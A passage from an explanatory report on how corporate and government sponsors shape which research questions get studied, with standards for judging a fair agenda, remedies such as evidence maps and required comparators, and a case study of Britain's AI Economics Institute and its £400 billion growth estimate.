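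They also counted the most common phrases in the articles. About 40% concerned molecular and cell biology and 15% concerned cancer, while 1% or less concerned germs or the environment. They concluded that drug companies help set the agenda of leading biomedical research.

That conclusion goes beyond what the map shows. A paper that Roche wrote with a university shows that they worked together, but not which of them chose the subject. Companies may have joined in because academics were already making progress on cancer. Six of the 30 journals specialise in cancer, so the sample was bound to contain many cancer papers. The most relevant comparison would be between the subjects of the companies' own papers and those in the rest of the field, but Testoni and colleagues left it for later.

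Neither side has strong evidence, because the surveys can miss a slant that arises through selection, and the map can't show whether a company leads a field or follows it.

### Tests that would separate the three routes

Better evidence would come from comparisons in which agenda-setting, selection and influence predict different things.

| Comparison | Agenda-setting predicts | Selection predicts | Influence predicts |
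|---|---|---|---|
| The same researcher before and after funding | A change of subject | The same subject and findings, but more papers | More favourable findings on the same question |
| Funded and rejected applicants | Only the funded group changes subject | Both groups were already on the subject | Findings become more favourable only in the funded group |
| A sponsor's calls and open competitions | Calls bring in people from other subjects | Calls attract people already on the subject | No particular difference in subject |

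Researchers have begun to make all three comparisons, though mainly for public agencies and foundations. In *Do thematic funding instruments lead researchers in new directions?*, Madsen and Nielsen studied 10,475 British grant recipients in physics, engineering and bioscience. They matched scientists who had won grants on themes set by the funder with similar scientists who had proposed their own aims. Those with themed grants changed their interests slightly more, but both groups tended to return to their earlier interests once the money ran out. This suggests that a company that wanted a lasting change would have to keep paying.

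Rejected applicants are an especially useful comparison for grant winners because they wanted the same money. *Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science?* compares scientists who answered targeted calls from the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research with similar scientists who did not apply. The applicants' work moved closer to the subject of the call than the non-applicants' did, but funded and rejected applicants did not differ significantly in how far their work moved.

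A hypothetical example shows why the choice of comparison group matters. Suppose that before a call for battery research, three groups of scientists each devote 20% of their papers to batteries. Five years later, the share is 45% among those who won funding, 42% among those who applied and were rejected, and 22% among those who never applied. The grants' apparent effect is 23 percentage points when funded scientists are compared with non-applicants, but only three when they are compared with rejected applicants.

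The other 20 points could be selection, if the applicants were already planning to work on batteries, or the call itself may have led them to the topic. Someone who spent months writing a proposal may look for another funder instead of dropping the idea, in which case the foundation changed the agenda of people it never paid. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know what the applicants were planning before the call came out, perhaps from earlier proposals or conference talks. It would also help to compare applicants who narrowly won with those who narrowly lost, since the strongest applicants may differ from the weakest in other ways.

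The Research on Research Institute says there is little evidence about how targeted funding compares with funding for subjects that researchers choose. *Research funding landscape analysis and effects of targeted funding for societal challenges* describes a plan for a larger study, which would compare more than 10,000 grants from 100 targeted programmes with over 80,000 grants from 70 other programmes. The funders are the Swiss and Norwegian research councils and the Novo Nordisk Foundation. For each grant, the researchers collect the lead scientist's publications from before and after the award. They will still have to allow for other reasons that scientists change direction. The Research on Research Institute's *Why researchers change direction* reports that these can include contacts between laboratories and whether the right reagents are available.

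Comparing funded applicants with rejected ones is harder for companies, because they seldom publish lists of the people they turned down. But outsiders can often see when a sponsor leaves, as the Council for Tobacco Research did in 1999. If its former grantees kept studying the same genes and receptors with other funding, the Council had probably found scientists who were already interested in those topics. If many of them changed subject, its grants had been keeping them on those topics. Researchers would also have to follow the students who trained in those laboratories and compare the topics they chose with those chosen by students from similar laboratories that never had tobacco money.

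## What a fair research agenda would be, and what could correct a slanted one

Even a perfect test of whether funding had changed which topics a field studies would not show whether the change was for the worse. Every funder sets an agenda, because no budget covers every question, and there can be good reasons to study some topics much more than others. Calling an agenda slanted therefore requires some idea of what a fair one would look like.

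### What informed citizens would choose

The philosopher Philip Kitcher proposed that science should pursue the questions citizens would choose after careful deliberation, an ideal he calls "well-ordered science". *Science's Social Responsibility*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes the procedure. Citizens start with different preferences, revise them as they learn more, and try to reach a consensus out of respect for what others want. Once they have agreed which problems matter and how much, impartial experts estimate how likely research is to deliver the results the citizens hope for. A disinterested arbitrator then draws up several possible agendas, and the citizens vote on them. Science is well ordered if actual funding decisions match the ones this process would produce, even if the process never takes place.

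Kitcher contrasts his ideal with the status quo, which a review in American Scientist describes as an agenda set by scientists together with the "paymasters" who can afford to support research. In his view, a soft drink company's interest in exercise research should count no more than anyone else's.

We can't know what these imaginary citizens would choose, and Larroulet Philippi argues in *Well-Ordered Science* that the ideal therefore provides no benchmark for judging a real agenda. Keren (2013), in *Kitcher on Well-Ordered Science*, questions whether there is any good argument for measuring science against an imaginary deliberation. A real vote has authority partly because people took part in it, which isn't true of an imaginary one. *Commercialization and the limits of well ordered science* adds that Kitcher did not take enough account of how commercial science has become, which limits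 the ideal as a practical guide.

Larroulet Philippi's objection is serious for anyone dividing up a budget, but it matters less for spotting a glaring omission. Nobody knows what share of alcohol research informed citizens would devote to cancer, but it is hard to imagine them approving a $100 million trial of daily drinking that was too small to assess cancer properly.

### Matching research to the size of the problem

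A simpler standard is to spend research money in proportion to the harm each problem does. Health researchers often measure this harm in years of healthy life lost. If a country loses 8 million healthy years to heart disease and 2 million to back pain, heart disease would get four times as much research money.

Unlike Kitcher's ideal, this standard gives a number that people can check. But the size of a problem is a poor guide to what another study would achieve. Doctors may already know how to prevent most cases of a very harmful disease and lack only the money to do it. The standard also gives no weight to harms that haven't happened yet, so it would assign no research to preventing an AI catastrophe.

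Disease burden is also too coarse a measure to catch most of the agenda-setting in this report's cases. A country could match its research spending exactly to the harm from obesity and schizophrenia even if every obesity study dealt with exercise and every schizophrenia trial gave the rival drug at the wrong dose.

### What a decision depends on

Economists have a finer standard, the value of information, which is how much better a decision would turn out if the decision-maker knew the answer. The earlier example of a plan to retrain office workers shows how to calculate it. The plan was worth +10 if AI advanced fast, which had a 0.3 chance, and −6 if it advanced slowly. Its expected value was −1.2, so without further research the government should reject it and get 0.

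Now suppose a study could reveal in advance which case would happen. The government would go ahead only if progress would be fast, and would gain 0.3 × 10 = 3 units on average. The study is therefore worth up to 3 units.

By contrast, another study could determine whether the plan's benefit under fast progress is 8 or 12. The plan is worth 0.3 × 8 − 4.2 = −1.8 if the benefit is 8, and −0.6 if it is 12. The government should reject the plan either way, so even a good study of this question is worth nothing for this decision.

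This standard can distinguish useful exercise studies from useless ones, which the burden standard can't. But it takes the list of options as given. Once American dental officials had decided that cutting out sugar was impractical, a test to rank foods by how much decay they caused had little bearing on their remaining choices. A sponsor that can keep an option off the list can make research on it look worthless. The standard also undervalues basic research, since nobody studying how cells regulate their genes can name the decision their work will improve.

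The three standards will often lead to different spending priorities, but some gaps matter under all three. For example, drinkers would want to know whether a daily drink causes cancer, cancer is a large burden, and governments have to write drinking guidelines. The balance between medical uses and harms in cannabis research is much harder to judge, because a patient in pain, a parent and a drug regulator may each need a different answer.

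### Undone science

Another way to find gaps is to ask the people who live with a problem. Scott Frickel and colleagues (2010) used the term "undone science" for research that social movements or other civic groups think would be useful but that nobody funds or completes. One of their cases concerned people living beside refineries and chemical plants. Residents wanted to know what they were breathing during the short bursts of pollution they could smell, but regulators mostly judged the air by averages over long periods. Even accurate averages couldn't show what was in the air during a burst, so residents started collecting their own samples in buckets.

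A study doesn't deserve money just because a group wants it. The question may be unanswerable, or the group may want evidence for a campaign it has already begun. Some people also have no group to speak for them. Workers who will lose their jobs to AI in five years can't organise the way residents near a refinery can, because they don't yet know who they are. Undone science is most useful as a source of candidate questions, which people can then judge by the other standards.

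### The defence that sponsors only add knowledge

The strongest defence of sponsors is that their money pays for research that would not otherwise be done. If Coca-Cola had not paid for exercise research, it might have spent the money on advertising. We would then know less about exercise and no more about soda. On this view, critics who want research on soda should fund it themselves, and have no reason to complain about sound studies of something else.

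This defence was correct in the version of the invented example where the sponsor left the trials of the harm alone. But additional money doesn't automatically bring additional scientists. If a grant pays for a statistician who would otherwise have worked on soda, it displaces that research even though the money is new. Established scientists are expensive to move to a new topic, so any displacement probably affects mostly students and the few teams able to run large trials.

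Space in widely read journals is scarce too. Suppose a leading journal receives 50 good papers on exercise and 50 on sugary drinks each year, has room for 50, and chooses without favouring either subject. It publishes about 25 of each. If company grants then cause the number of exercise papers to double, the journal will publish about 33 papers on exercise and 17 on drinks, even though the drinks researchers have written as many papers as before. The rejected drinks papers will probably appear somewhere less prominent.

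How much this matters depends on how people read the research. A reviewer who searches a database for studies of sugary drinks will find all 50. A doctor who skims the leading journal will see 17 instead of 25, and may wrongly conclude that scientists now think drinks matter less. The extra exercise papers benefit the reviewer, but they may harm the doctor's understanding even though they have displaced no research.

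A company can also take up attention without funding any research, by publicising other people's studies. O'Connor and Freeborn conclude that governments need policies to separate industry from science more strictly and to regulate how companies communicate with the public about science. Strict separation would prevent some slanted agendas, but it would also end sound studies that nobody else would pay for. Rules on publicity would leave those studies alone, so they are a better fit where the funding is additional and the harm comes from the advertising.

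The defence succeeds when the sponsor's studies use people and facilities that would not have gone to the neglected question, and when readers can easily find out what else is known. A company's placebo trial of its own new drug usually meets both conditions. The American alcohol trial probably would not have, because there may be room for only one trial of that size. If the $100 million study had reported that moderate drinking looked safe, a public funder would have found it hard to justify paying for a better one. The defence also fails when private money replaces lost public money, because the field then has a different sponsor but no extra research.

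### Remedies that check one study at a time

The most common remedy is to make researchers disclose who paid them. At the National Academies workshop, Lisa Bero said that disclosure does not eliminate sponsors' biases and only makes them easier to study. This is especially true of bias in which questions get researched, because a study that was never done has no disclosure statement. A reader who learns that Coca-Cola paid for an exercise study knows to check it carefully, but may find nothing wrong with it and still not learn that a study of soda is missing. Still, good disclosure would let researchers compare topics by funder across a whole field, which Fabbri and colleagues could not do because so few papers mentioned food industry money.

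Checks for risk of bias have the same limit. Company-sponsored drug trials usually do as well on these checks as other trials, and Bero attributed this largely to regulation. Researchers can fix a measure in advance, as Anthropic's economists did, but the company still chooses the measure.

Sponsors may also help write the standards for judging and using evidence. Bero described how the tobacco industry promoted rules that would have demanded larger effects before a product was accepted as harmful. If such a rule required regulators to ignore any increase in risk smaller than a doubling, they would disregard a 25% increase in disease risk from second-hand smoke, however many excellent studies found it. Bero also pointed to the Brussels declaration, a statement of principles for using science in policy. Of its 165 named supporters, 26 had ties to the tobacco or alcohol industries, and the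 declaration matched a plan for influencing science policy that the tobacco industry had developed 20 years earlier.

Her remedies include open data, independent publishers and setting research priorities in public. The last of these deals most directly with the choice of questions.

### Remedies that change the questions

**Maps of missing evidence.** Researchers can draw a grid with treatments or causes down the side and outcomes along the top, and fill each cell with the studies that exist. In the invented example, the map would show about 43,600 people in trials of the benefit and 400 in trials of the harm. It should count participants as well as papers, because a count of papers alone would show one trial in each cell. The map can't reveal a row that nobody thought to include, and somebody still has to pay for the studies that would fill the gaps.

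**Priorities set with patients and the public.** In Britain, the James Lind Alliance brings patients, carers and clinicians together to agree on the most important unanswered questions about a condition. Crowe, Fenton and colleagues (2015) compared the treatments in these lists with those in registered British trials. Drugs made up 18% of the treatments that patients and clinicians wanted studied, 37% of those in non-commercial trials and 86% of those in commercial trials. The gap is unsurprising for companies, but public and charitable funders also tested drugs about twice as often as the lists would suggest. The comparison shows this mismatch, but it doesn't show that the lists have since changed what funders pay for.

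This is the closest real procedure to Kitcher's deliberation, though the people who volunteer for it may not be typical of patients.

**Several sponsors can pool their money** and let independent scientists choose the projects. The Health Effects Institute in Boston has worked this way since 1980, with money from vehicle makers and the US Environmental Protection Agency. In 2000 it published a reanalysis that largely confirmed earlier findings, disputed by industry, that linked fine particles in the air to early deaths. This is good evidence that its sponsors could not control the answers, but weaker evidence that they could not control the questions, since the institute's subject was settled when it began.

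A pooled fund has to keep sponsors out of both the appointment of the people who choose grants and the design of the studies. Passing the money through a separate body isn't enough by itself. Tobacco companies had set up the Council whose scientists chose the grants, and alcohol companies discussed the design of the drinking trial before paying for it through a foundation.

**Required comparators.** A government that pays for drugs can insist on the comparison it needs. Since 2011, companies launching a new drug in Germany have had to show how it compares with a standard treatment specified by a public committee, and the result affects the price. Wieseler, McGauran and Kaiser (2019) reported that for 125 of 216 drugs assessed by 2017, or 58%, the evidence did not prove any added benefit over standard care. Some of those drugs may still be better than the standard treatment, because the company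 may never have run a trial that could show it. But under this rule a missing comparison counts against the sponsor, while elsewhere it might go unnoticed.

**Legal access to data.** Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers apply to a national regulator, and their research has to concern risks to society within the EU, such as harm to children or elections. This makes it harder for companies to share data only for convenient questions, because the researcher proposes the question and the regulator rules on it. A separate part of the article covers public data, and in December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers access to it. However, a legal right to data can't help when a company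 never collected the data.

### Britain's AI Economics Institute

Governments can also do the neglected research themselves. In June 2026 Britain set up the AI Economics Institute, chaired by the Nobel laureate economist Simon Johnson. According to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Economics Institute* (2026), it will collect evidence on how AI affects productivity, jobs and growth, and build models and scenarios. The institute advises on evidence and does not set policy.

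A recent embarrassment in Britain shows why a government might want its own models. The government's 2025 plan for AI said the technology could add £400 billion to the economy by 2030. In October, the AI minister told Parliament that the number came from a 2023 report commissioned by Google (Stan, 2026, *UK AI growth figure of £400bn came from a Google report*). That report said AI could create this value "under the right conditions". The government's own estimate is £55 billion to £140 billion, with a central figure of £120 billion. The minister called this range "hugely uncertain".

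The priorities of the UK government's AI Economics Institute cover several of the gaps in existing models. Its prospectus, *AI Economics Institute (AIEI)* (2026), lists questions about how income is divided between workers and owners, whether AI concentrates markets, and what determines how quickly businesses adopt it. It promises scenarios in which the economy adjusts in different ways, not only at different speeds. The institute also hopes to use records from the tax authority and the national statistics office, which, unlike a chatbot's logs, could show people leaving jobs.

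The Institute's independence is less certain. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft signed a joint statement promising close collaboration, and the government agreed to form a working group with them to "accelerate the Institute's research agenda". The statement doesn't commit the companies to hand over any particular records, so they could speed up research on some questions more than others by choosing what to share.

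The UK government's *Government to partner with tech companies, trade unions and industry leaders* lists another 33 organisations, again including Microsoft, that agreed to provide information on how they use AI at work. Under the government's *AI Adoption Insights agreement* (2026), they will provide aggregated data, which may include examples of how they have used AI. Businesses that volunteer for such an agreement are probably prouder than most of how they have treated their staff.

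The government also has a stake in the answer. It launched the institute at a summit on AI adoption, alongside more than £200 million to help make Britain the fastest adopter in the G7. The prospectus says that government policy priorities will shape the institute's research. This applies the value-of-information standard but also shows its weakness, since none of the priority questions is about whether the government should slow or restrict the use of AI at work. The institute will also publish only "selected analysis", so outsiders may not learn what it finds on awkward subjects.

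Anthropic's $200 million research fund is several times larger than the institute's budget. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced £10 million a year for work on how AI will change jobs and industry. *Healey vows AI will not 'leave workers behind' in £600m Budget package* (Koopman, 2026) reports that the package includes an additional £23 million over three years for the institute. At £10 million a year, the total would be £30 million, so the annual figure may include money the institute already had.

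The institute has also had an unsettled start. Computer Weekly reports that a new government decided to disband the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, one of the institute's two parent departments. Ministers still seem committed to the institute, and in August they said they would open it to cooperation with other G7 countries, though only by sharing evidence where this is in Britain's interest, according to the UK government's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services*.

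### How to read a sponsored literature

Most readers can't change what gets funded, but they can avoid drawing the wrong conclusion from it. If a sponsored study is sound, they should believe its findings on the question it tested. If they dismissed a good exercise study because Coca-Cola paid for it, they would know less about exercise.

They should then write down what a funder with no stake in the result would want to know, preferably before reading much of the literature, because reading it will draw their attention to the questions already studied. It helps to ask what the people affected would want to know, what else researchers could have compared the product with, and which harms would take longest to appear. Here is a short list of questions for the £400 billion estimate.

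| Question | Does the £400 billion figure answer it? | Where else to look |
|---|---|---|
| How much could AI add to the British economy by 2030 if conditions were right? | Yes | |
| How much is it likely to add? | No | The government's central estimate is £120 billion |
| Who would get the money? | No | The new institute plans to study this |
| What would happen to workers whose tasks AI takes over? | No | The new institute plans to study this |
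| Would workers do better if businesses adopted AI more slowly? | No | Not among the institute's priority questions |

A question missing from the list is not evidence of harm. Google didn't ask whether slower adoption would be better for workers, but that is no reason to assume it would be, and it might be worse. On an unanswered question, a reader should believe roughly what they would have believed without the sponsored studies, unless those studies bear on it indirectly, as research on one cause of obesity does on another. A reader who saw fifty more estimates of what AI could add under the right conditions should not feel better informed about who would lose their job.
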